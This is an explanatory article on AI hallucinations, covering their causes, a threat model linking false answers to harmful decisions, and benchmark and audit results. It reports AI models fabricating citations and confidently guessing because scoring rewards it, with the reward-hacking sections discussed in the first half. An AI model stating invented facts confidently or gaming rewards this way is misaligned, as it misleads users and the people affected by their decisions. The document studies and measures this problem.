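# Do AI hallucinations misinform people or worsen their decisions? A threat model and the evidence

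## What an AI hallucination is and when it counts as harm

An AI hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact, without anyone having instructed it to deceive. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce more text like it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Nobody disputes that these programs produce falsehoods, including their makers. Whether the falsehoods misinform people or worsen their decisions is a separate and less settled question, because a falsehood has no effect until somebody believes it or acts on it.

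In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB means. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know. Some computer scientists dislike the word "hallucination" for such errors because it suggests a mind that perceives things. They prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", but "hallucination" is still the common term.

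Researchers also disagree about how much the word "hallucination" should cover. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it for "plausible but false statements". *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, uses it for statements that lack support both in what the model learned during training and in the documents in front of it. It treats bad search results, stale training data and slips of reasoning as separate faults. The definitions differ when a model faithfully repeats a myth from its training text, because the statement is false but has some support. People repairing the model need this distinction, but readers cannot see it and may be misled either way, so OpenAI's wider definition is better for questions about harm.

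### Neighbouring kinds of falsehood

Disinformation is deliberate falsehood, so it doesn't count as hallucination. If a propagandist has a chatbot write a fake news story about a failing bank, the story is false because the propagandist wanted it to be. Fiction on request doesn't count for a similar reason. Opinions don't count either, because they can't be checked against facts. A chatbot's claim that Lisbon has more inhabitants than Porto can be checked, but not its view that Lisbon is prettier. An opinion can still contain a hallucination, as when a chatbot recommends Lisbon for a museum that doesn't exist.

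False claims from a model told to persuade are harder to classify. Someone who asks a model to win people over to a policy has not necessarily asked for lies, but the model may still invent statistics. Because of the instruction, these inventions favor the policy and appear among other arguments for it. If readers then change their minds, either the false claims or the arguments may be the cause. Such claims are best treated separately from hallucinations, which occur in answers to people who only wanted information.

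An AI system can also state something false by accurately repeating a false source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with search results, cited an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as factual. If the summary had attributed the claim to a satirical article, it would have been accurate and not a hallucination. Because it presented the claim as true, it meets the wider definition, even though a satirist invented the claim and the system's error was to treat satire as fact.

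### Why language models produce confident falsehoods

A language model first learns by predicting the next word. A large model seldom makes spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so unless the training text repeats a particular birthday, the model can learn what birthdays look like without learning that one. Kalai and colleagues formalise this by using the model to classify statements as valid or erroneous. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a higher probability than it would have if probability were spread evenly over all possible errors. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate of at least 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ, where *m* is the classifier's error rate, |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays,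 the last two terms are small. In an idealised setting, it follows that a model's hallucination rate before any further training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them often. Invented references fit this account less well, because other texts mention most publications repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suspect that models invent them because neural networks store titles poorly.

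Later training, in which developers tune the model to give useful answers, could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. OpenAI compared two of its own models on a set of factual questions. One almost never abstained, and answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts the first model ahead. Human raters can also encourage guessing, because much of this later training follows their preferences and, according to *On the Fundamental Limits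 of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Such scoring favours guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but the evidence that it causes the hallucinations people encounter is only suggestive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared freely downloadable models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions in law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply citations because someone asked for them, and Naboulsi's own conclusion about reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested the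 mechanism more directly. They trained six models with rewards that depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer also earned credit for any false statements in the reasoning before it. The models' recall of those false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, against 0.17 for comparable statements that had earned no reward, and the models became less likely to abstain. The effect is modest, and it comes from multiple-choice questions, which do not show what a model would write unprompted.

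Hallucination is not strictly inevitable, because a model that cannot answer a question can still abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, but the proof does not rule out abstaining. Current models can do this to some extent. When Kalai and colleagues included the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, four leading models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But they still answered too often, and at the two highest penalties all four would have scored better by never answering.

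### What a web search changes

Many chatbots can now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. This does more to ensure that a cited source exists than that it supports the claim. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that web search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for one OpenAI model and from 38.6% to 7.0% for one of Anthropic's. The share of claims whose content lacked support fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for the OpenAI model and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Anthropic's. The questions were hard, both models now have successors, and a claim that its source doesn't support may still be true. The difference between the two kinds of error matters more than the exact rates, because a reader who clicks a link and finds a real, relevant page has some reason to feel reassured and may not read on.

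AI models can cite sources less accurately when they search more. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had two models write cited reports, allowing between 2 and 150 uses of their search tools. The links kept working as searches increased, but the share of claims that the cited page supported dropped from 79% to 17% for one model and from 80% to 58% for the other.

A chatbot with a search tool may also answer without using it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes how *Wired* asked chatbots about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after US forces had seized him. ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT ran a search and answered correctly. Perplexity's answer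 to *Wired* went further than ChatGPT's and suggested that "sensational claims" of a capture probably came from misinformation. The false answer gave a person who correctly believed Maduro had been captured a reason to abandon that belief.

Even when an assistant searches the web, it can find a bad source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims from topics prone to misinformation and found that GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive subjects. When the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

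### Hallucination as a kind of misinformation

Shao follows earlier communication research in defining misinformation broadly, as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the intent behind it. A false hallucination meets this definition, but Shao argues that it is a distinct kind of misinformation. Research on human misinformation attributes falsehoods to bias, motivated reasoning or a wish to deceive in the people who spread them. A language model's falsehoods come instead from flaws in the training data, a training process that outsiders can hardly inspect, and filters that miss subtle errors. Shao compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through when the holes line up. A user's question starts the process, but nobody chooses the particular falsehood, so remedies that assume a communicator with beliefs and aims may be poorly suited to it.

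Intent probably matters little here. A friend who misremembers the time of a train doesn't intend to mislead either, and the broad definition already covers honest mistakes. On Shao's account, the difference is that the friend has some awareness of whether the statement is true, while the model has none. That difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the errors, but it does not by itself mean that they affect the listener differently. The listener gets the same wrong time from either source and needs the same correction.

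Shao notes this gap but doesn't resolve it, asking whether hallucinations are just technical errors or influence public decisions as human misinformation does. They might have such influence because the answers are fluent, sound authoritative and have no visible author whose agenda a reader might allow for. But Shao calls this persuasiveness speculative and asks for empirical tests. The PGGB answers suggest that any influence may be of a different sort. A rumour spreads one falsehood to many people, whereas three chatbots produced three unrelated errors, which seem less likely to create a shared false belief. Each error can still do just as much harm to the person who receives it, and when many answers draw on the same false web page, they can all repeat the same error.

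### From a false statement to damage

An AI system can produce a false statement, someone can believe it, the statement can change a decision, and the decision can do damage. Each of the first three can happen without the next, and much confusion about the harm of hallucinations comes from treating all four outcomes as the same.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her local pharmacy is open until six on Sundays, when it actually closes at two. If she remembers the correct hours, she won't believe the chatbot. If she doesn't, she may believe the answer but never act on it. Or she may put off her trip from noon until four, find the pharmacy closed, and buy the same cough syrup at the supermarket next door. In that case the false answer changed her decision but did her no real harm. But if she was going to collect her heart medicine, and she misses a dose and falls ill as a result, the false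 answer has harmed her.

Real cases are less orderly than this. She might doubt the answer but go at four anyway in case it's right, so her decision changes even though she doesn't believe the answer. The medicine might be for her father, so the person harmed would not be the person who asked. The chance that one step leads to the next will also differ between cough syrup and heart medicine, and any estimate of expected harm has to include that chance.

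A material change is a change in a belief or decision that would not have happened without the false statement and that has a consequence someone would care about. If the woman works until half past three on Sundays and would have gone at four whatever the chatbot said, the false statement made no material change, because she would have found the door closed anyway. If she asked only out of curiosity, her belief did change, but with no consequence anyone would care about. A change in belief can be material even if it leads to no decision. If a chatbot falsely connected her neighbour with a fraud and she thought less of him for it, he would care. How much people care depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false figure for how much weight an elevator can carry.

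The words "without the false statement" allow two comparisons. We can compare the false answer with a correct one, which would have prevented the woman's wasted trip. We can also compare the chatbot, with its usual mix of right and wrong answers, with whatever she would have used instead. If the pharmacy's own website also listed six o'clock, she would have made the same trip without any AI, so access to the chatbot left her no worse off that day. If the chatbot gives her the right hours for the post office and the dentist, she may be better off overall for having it, despite the wasted trip.

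## A threat model from false output to worse decision

If an AI gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy, the harm depends on who asks, what she needs and what else she could have consulted. Security engineers make a similar judgement when they decide which flaws in a computer system deserve attention. They use threat modelling, which means working out what could be harmed, how the harm could happen, which safeguards it would have to get past, and how likely and serious it would be. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, reduces the method to four questions about a system: what its makers are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did that well enough.

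### Threats without an attacker

Most threat models assume an attacker who wants to do damage. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2012, bases the likelihood of an attack on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. This method doesn't work for hallucinations, which have no intent or target. But the guide also covers human error, equipment failure and natural disasters, and for these it bases likelihood on historical evidence and data. Hallucinations need the same approach, so estimating how often a chatbot will invent a drug dose requires counting how often it happens.

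Past frequencies predict accidents better than attacks, because attackers change their plans when they meet a safeguard. NIST calls this threat shifting. For example, a burglar who finds a better lock on a bank's door tries the window. Hallucinations involve no such adversary, so a check that catches seven errors in ten should keep catching about that share as long as the model, the questions and the people checking stay the same.

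The guide also separates the chance that an event happens from the chance that it then does harm, and this distinction is useful for a chatbot's errors.

### The steps from answer to loss

If an AI system wrongly states that two common medicines are safe to take together, somebody's health is at stake. In other cases, the stake might be money, liberty, a reputation, a vote or simply an accurate picture of the world. Who bears the loss, and who could prevent it, depends on where the statement goes.

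When a man asks a chatbot about his tablets, nobody else sees a false answer, so nobody else can correct it, but only he is at risk. Software at his clinic might instead write the false statement into his medical notes, making it part of an official document. Doctors who read the notes later may not know that software wrote them, and they have good reason to trust a clinic's notes. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions a case of this kind, in which OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper put fabricated content into transcripts of medical conversations.

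A health website may also publish the statement. This puts more people at risk, since thousands might read it, but it also raises the chance of a correction, since one reader might be a pharmacist who writes in to complain. Finally, software may use the statement without anyone reading it. A pharmacy's ordering software, for example, might approve a repeat prescription based on it. Software acts on whatever its rules accept, even a doubtful claim that might make a person hesitate, so the only safeguards are those its designers built in.

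Something may stop the error along each route. The model may decline to answer, the man may remember what his doctor told him, the leaflet in the box may contradict the chatbot, or the pharmacist may notice the combination. But these safeguards can fail together, so their number is a poor guide to how much protection they give. If the pharmacist asks the same chatbot, the extra check may add almost nothing. People also underuse safeguards. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites research suggesting that people in a cooperative conversation seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a booking, for example, is trying to sort out the booking and may not think to check the answer.

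The harm from a false output varies widely. The regular users of language models in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) treated hallucinations as a routine nuisance, but they put output that could damage their work, safety or professional standing in a separate category. One of them had received advice to sterilise some frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. That harm would have been irreversible, whereas an ordinary wrong answer only requires the user to try again.

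*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws a similar distinction for medical answers. False instructions about treatment, which medicines to avoid or how urgently to seek help may be far more dangerous than other errors. The paper therefore proposes scoring answers by whether they contain language that could plausibly lead to harm if a patient acted on it, without judging whether the answers are correct. Such a score reflects how much harm an error could do, not how often errors occur, and a sound instruction to stop taking a tablet may score as badly as a false one.

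### How OWASP and NIST describe the risk

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. As Respan (2026), a company that tests AI agents, points out, OWASP renamed the 2023 list's Overreliance entry Misinformation, which moved the focus from the user's behaviour to the output. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names hallucination as a major cause of misinformation and adds that overreliance makes the problem worse, because people use false information in important decisions without checking it. The recommended remedies include better retrieval of sources, human review, automatic checks and user training. In one scenario, attackers publish malicious software under names that coding assistants tend to invent. In another, which involves no attacker, a company releases an inaccurate medical chatbot,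 patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit.

The entry begins by listing security breaches, damage to reputation and legal liability, which fall mainly on the organisation that runs the software. Patients appear in the scenario, but it ends with the company's damages. A patient who acts on a false answer and never sues costs the company nothing, but suffers the same harm as one who sues. OWASP also doesn't estimate how often its examples occur, or compare the medical chatbot with what patients would have consulted without it.

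OWASP (2026) revised the list in August 2026 and moved Misinformation from ninth place to seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new definition covers information credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action, so it now includes the route in which no person reads the output. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary on the list, gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist and an engineer spends three hours searching for it.

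The new ranking also draws on incident data for the first time. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave these data a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners the rest. Invicti reports that Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. OWASP concludes that practitioners underestimate the risk. That may be right, but public databases include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and they don't count the uses that went well. OWASP itself keeps prompt injection, in which an input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, in first place despite a low incident count, because it believes strong defences keep the count down. Differences in defences and reporting may also explain part of why the misinformation count is high.

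In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST calls the problem "confabulation", a term it also uses for answers that contradict the prompt or the system's earlier statements. NIST describes how harm happens more fully than OWASP does, saying that users believe the false content, often because it sounds confident, and then act on it or pass it on. In its example, a false summary of a patient's records leads doctors to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. But NIST splits this chain across three risks, with overreliance under "Human-AI Configuration" and the spread of false content under "Information Integrity".

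NIST says only that the downstream scale and impact of confabulations are difficult to estimate. Any estimate needs a baseline, which NIST discusses in a footnote about bias. It notes there that the notion of harm "presumes some baseline scenario" that the harmful factor makes worse, and it prefers examples in which people end up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. NIST does not apply this test to false answers in its description of confabulation.

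### Putting numbers on the chain

The expected harm from false answers is roughly

harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *c* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of consequential uses, meaning times when someone asks an AI system about something that bears on a decision. The share of those uses in which the answer contains a false statement bearing on the decision is *p*. The chance that someone catches the false statement in time is *d*, the chance that an uncaught one changes the decision is *c*, and the average loss when it does is *L*.

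Take some invented numbers. People consult a chatbot about 1,000,000 decisions, and 2% of the answers contain a false statement that matters, which makes 20,000 false answers. People catch 70% of these, so 6,000 get through. One in ten of those changes what somebody does:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 600

If each of the 600 changed decisions costs $50 on average, the harm comes to $30,000. Now suppose that the same people had used an ordinary search engine for the same decisions. They would have met false statements slightly more often, 3% of the time, and caught only 60% of them:

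1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1,200

The chatbot causes 600 bad decisions and still halves the total.

These numbers separate the two comparisons from the pharmacy example. The effect of a false answer is the change in belief or decision from receiving it instead of a correct one, here a 3% chance (0.3 × 0.1) of a worse decision. The net effect of access to AI is the difference between people who use it and people who use their ordinary alternative, here 600 fewer bad decisions. An experiment can therefore show that false answers mislead people without showing that AI leaves them worse off.

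The chatbot may mislead different people than the search engine would have. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the chatbot spares 1,200 people a bad decision and leads 600 others to make one they would have avoided with the search engine. A health minister might accept that exchange, but the 600 are still worse off, and a court hearing one of their claims would probably care more about the false answer than about the average. In a case against Air Canada that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

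The comparison is sensitive to *d*. If people caught only 40% of the chatbot's errors, it would cause 1,200 bad decisions, as many as the search engine. If they caught even fewer, it would cause more bad decisions than the search engine despite its lower error rate. People might well check a chatbot less, since it usually gives one answer, while a page of search results shows several sources side by side. Blanchard and colleagues find that nobody has yet shown whether chatbots that speak for organisations reduce scrutiny compared with conventional search.

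A better model can also make its users less careful. NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI as it becomes more reliable. If the error rate in the example fell from 2% to 1% and the share of errors people catch fell from 70% to 40%, the number of bad decisions would stay at 600.

Multiplying factors from different studies can give the wrong answer, because each factor has to describe the cases left after the earlier steps. Suppose that half of the 20,000 false answers are glaring and half are subtle. People catch 95% of the glaring errors and act on 1% of those they miss, but they catch only 45% of the subtle errors and act on 19% of those they miss. The simple averages are still 70% and 10%, which would give 600 changed decisions. The actual number is 1,050, because most of the errors people miss are subtle, and they are more likely to act on those. A researcher who shows everybody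 the same glaring error and measures how many act on it will underestimate *c* for the errors people actually miss.

The formula counts only the damage from false statements, so it also leaves out the time people spend checking answers and the correct answers that some people will reject. Checking a million answers for two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours. A full measure of the net effect of access would have to add the good decisions people make because of correct answers they would not have found otherwise.

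### Harms that don't simply add up

Multiplication works only if each bad decision does its harm separately, but in an election the harm depends on how the decisions combine. A chatbot that gives 600 voters in one close district the same wrong closing time for the polls may change who wins, harming people who never used it. If it instead gave 600 voters across the country unrelated errors about the candidates, the effects would largely cancel out.

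It therefore matters whether an error repeats. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model that make the same error on a medical test, which an ordinary benchmark treats as identical. But some errors come and go as users reword the question, while others persist. An error that comes and goes can confuse even an expert and tempts people to pick the answer they like, though someone who asks twice may notice it. Asking twice doesn't expose a persistent error, and everyone who asks may receive it. NIST calls a wider version of this problem "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations depend on the same model for decisions such as hiring and lending, and so may fail together.

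An average loss can mislead when a few losses are much larger than the rest. Suppose that 599 of the 600 bad decisions cost $20 each and one, a faulty repair to a bridge, costs $5 million. The average loss is about $8,350, which is far from the loss in any single case. A researcher who examined 200 of the 600 at random would have a two in three chance of missing the bridge and, having missed it, would estimate the average loss at $20.

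Trust is even harder to fit into this model, because it changes over many answers and no single answer need change a decision. A woman who has caught her chatbot in several errors may ignore it when it correctly warns her about a medicine. The earlier false answers led her to ignore the warning, but none of them was about the medicine, so *p* doesn't count them. NIST similarly warns that false content may erode public trust in valid evidence.

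### Who is most exposed

The formula suggests which people and decisions to worry about. People catch fewer errors when claims are hard to check, when they are in a hurry, and when nobody else reads the answer before they act. They also catch fewer without timely feedback, because someone who never finds out which answers were wrong can't learn which kinds to doubt. Losses are larger when nobody can reverse the decision, and they affect more people when the person deciding has authority over others, who may bear the loss without having seen the answer. All of these conditions lie outside the AI system, so the same false sentence can do much more harm in one workplace than in another.

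The table applies the criteria to six groups. Its entries are predictions from the nature of each role and not findings.

| Group | Checking | Feedback | Second reader | Haste | Reversal | Authority over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Hard without training | Days to years | Often none | When symptoms are frightening | Sometimes impossible | Only as carers |
| Self-represented litigants | Hard without training | When the opponent or judge responds | None before filing | Court deadlines | Hard after a ruling | None |
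| Judges | Easy for citations | On appeal, if at all | Clerks, sometimes colleagues | Heavy caseloads | By appeal | Great |
| Police | Hard on the street | Months later or never | A supervisor, then a prosecutor | Often great | Incomplete after an arrest | Great |
| Voters | Easy for polling hours, harder for policy | Almost none | None | Little before polling day | At the next election | Small individually |
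| Programmers | Easy if the code fails | Seconds for a crash, months for a security flaw | Reviewers and automated tests | Common | Usually possible | Over users of the software |

By the criteria, false reassurance should harm patients more than false alarm. A patient whom a chatbot frightens for no reason may go to a doctor, who then checks the answer, but a patient who is wrongly reassured stays at home and nobody checks it.

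People who represent themselves in court probably file false citations more often than lawyers do, because they lack legal training and may lack access to legal databases. But the opponent and the judge read what they file, so a false citation is more likely to make the litigant lose time, money or credibility than to produce a wrong ruling. That protection is weaker when neither side has a lawyer. Judges can check a citation in minutes, so few false ones are likely to end up in a ruling, but each one that does affects the parties directly and may mislead later courts.

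Police officers do badly on nearly every criterion. An officer who acts on a false summary of someone's record may arrest them before they have seen the summary or had a chance to correct it. Such errors may be far rarer than medical ones, but the average loss is probably high.

For voters, errors about procedure should matter more than errors about policy. A false closing time can keep a committed voter at home, and she can't vote the next day. A false claim about a candidate's tax plan should have less effect because she has formed other impressions over years. Programmers find out quickly when code crashes, so most of the errors they receive should only delay them. The serious harm should come from flaws that leave the program running, such as a security gap.

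Any of these predictions could be wrong. Anxious patients may check everything they read, and experts may check less than novices because they trust themselves to spot errors.

### Do small errors accumulate?

Researchers disagree about how much false content from AI matters to society as a whole. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, for three reasons. A larger supply of misinformation need not mean that people consume more of it, since most people see little and the minority who want it can already find plenty. Making it more convincing adds little, because its makers could already produce convincing material and often succeed without it. Personalising it has a limited effect, since the evidence that tailored political messages are much more persuasive is weak, and the messages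 still have to reach their targets.

All three arguments concern content that somebody makes and tries to spread, so they apply only partly to hallucinations. The limit on demand largely disappears, because few people look for false news, but someone who asks a chatbot about their medication wants the answer that contains the falsehood. A low value of *c* may still apply. If one false story seldom changes anyone's vote, one false answer probably seldom does either. That is less reassuring about the dose of a medicine, because most people have no settled opinion on it for the answer to overcome.

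Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry about errors too subtle to attract attention. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that these answers accumulate and slowly make knowledge worse and more uniform, harming science, education and the truths that a democratic society shares. On this view, a search for 600 bad decisions would miss the damage, which is to what people take as known.

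Whether errors accumulate depends on how fast people correct them. If 1,000 new false statements enter reference works each year and editors remove a fifth of the existing ones annually, the number settles at 5,000, where removals equal arrivals. If the errors are so subtle that editors remove only a twentieth each year, it settles at 20,000. It grows without limit only if some errors are never found. So subtlety makes careless speech more dangerous, but errors don't necessarily keep accumulating. Reference works also contained errors before AI, and editors may use AI to find them, so the total should be compared with the number of errors that would have existed without AI.

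Knowledge becomes more uniform only if the same error recurs, either because a model repeats it to everyone or because AI-written falsehoods enter the training text of later models. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes the second route as possible. The careless speech argument is for now a forecast with a plausible mechanism. More data support the argument that fears are overblown, but those data concern a different kind of falsehood.

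Wachter and colleagues conclude that developers should have a legal duty to reduce careless speech. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Wachter complained that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. A general duty suits this kind of harm because people can't easily sue over a loss they can't trace to a particular answer. European law already provides part of such a duty. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, can treat hallucinations as a systemic risk, for instance when they produce false statements about individuals. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also recognises them as a potential systemic risk, but the paper argues that the Act's rules for general-purpose models fit them poorly. It also notes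 that hallucination rates fall as models become larger and newer. Even so, a model that errs half as often but answers three times as many questions gives 50% more false answers.

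## Tests of how often AI systems state false things

The threat model's worked example used an invented value of 2% for *p*, the share of answers that contain a false statement that matters. To measure the real value, some researchers test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Others audit a product that the public already uses by asking it questions a patient or voter might ask and grading the replies.

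### How a benchmark scores an answer

A model can answer a factual question correctly, incorrectly or partially, or it can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score is that share minus the share it answers incorrectly, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals.

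The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it differs from *p*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% partly answered or unanswered. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. This rate is useful to the model's developers because it describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer, but a reader who wants to know how often the model is wrong needs the 12%.

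As in OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models, the model that gives more correct answers can also give more false ones. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it was wrong about 37% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower accuracy of 55% but a net score of 33, so it was wrong only about 22% of the time.

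A model should decline to answer more readily when a mistake would do more harm. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model with a chance *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from answering. That is positive only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The net score sets *k* at 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. A model that followed this rule perfectly would still be wrong on 40% of the questions where its chance of being right was 60%. A false answer about the dose of a medicine might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good. In that case the model should answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right, so the model with the best net score is not necessarily the best one for a patient.

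Newer models make far fewer errors. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which means it was wrong about 24% of the time, twice as often as Fable 5.2. The improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy before it tested Fable 5.2. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, since models score almost the same on the published questions as on the unpublished ones.

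Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so wrong answers make up at most 4% of all its responses. But a low rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it can't answer.

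These questions test what a model can recall. Many are harder than anything most people ask, and nobody needed the answers. An audit comes closer to measuring *p* because it tests the product people use, usually with questions they might ask.

### News answers and search summaries

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) reported significant issues in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. The BBC/EBU toolkit defines an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user. This is close to what *p* requires, although the journalists were judging the effect on an imagined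 user.

The 20% figure is a better guide to false statements than the 45% figure, which also counts answers with poor sourcing. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. A missing link makes a true statement harder to check, but it doesn't misinform the reader. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, so they might have been stricter about sourcing than a typical reader.

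The figures are also old. BBC/EBU reports that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 results were still the ones in circulation in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The assistants have changed a great deal since those results, and 20% is probably too high for them now.

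Google's AI Overviews are summaries that reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. At the request of the *New York Times*, Oumi, a company that builds tools for detecting hallucinations, searched Google for the answers to more than 4,000 difficult factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. It ran the test in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved the summaries to a newer model. According to The Decoder, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

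The remaining 9% counts only wrong answers to the question itself. Overviews usually add other facts, and Oumi checked whether the cited pages supported those facts (they supported 67% of all claims) but not whether the facts were true. The share of overviews containing a false statement is therefore at least 9% and could be much higher.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not represent what people search for. The errors make little difference, because Gemini models' scores on a version that Google corrected are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. The second objection is stronger, because OpenAI built the test to be difficult, while people also search for easy things such as a shop's phone number.

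False summaries could do the most damage on health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians wrote grading criteria for each question. A language model applied these criteria to Google's AI overviews. Where the criteria included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed that check.

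For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for these questions, 22.2% made such a claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check. This suggests that a grader who only looks for errors will miss many that a physician would anticipate.

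If 22.2% of those 2,065 overviews contained a claim the physicians had warned against, then at least about 13% of all the overviews with usable text did. The estimate depends on the automated grader, which agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. It also depends on the questions, which were longer than typical searches, though short questions gave similar results.

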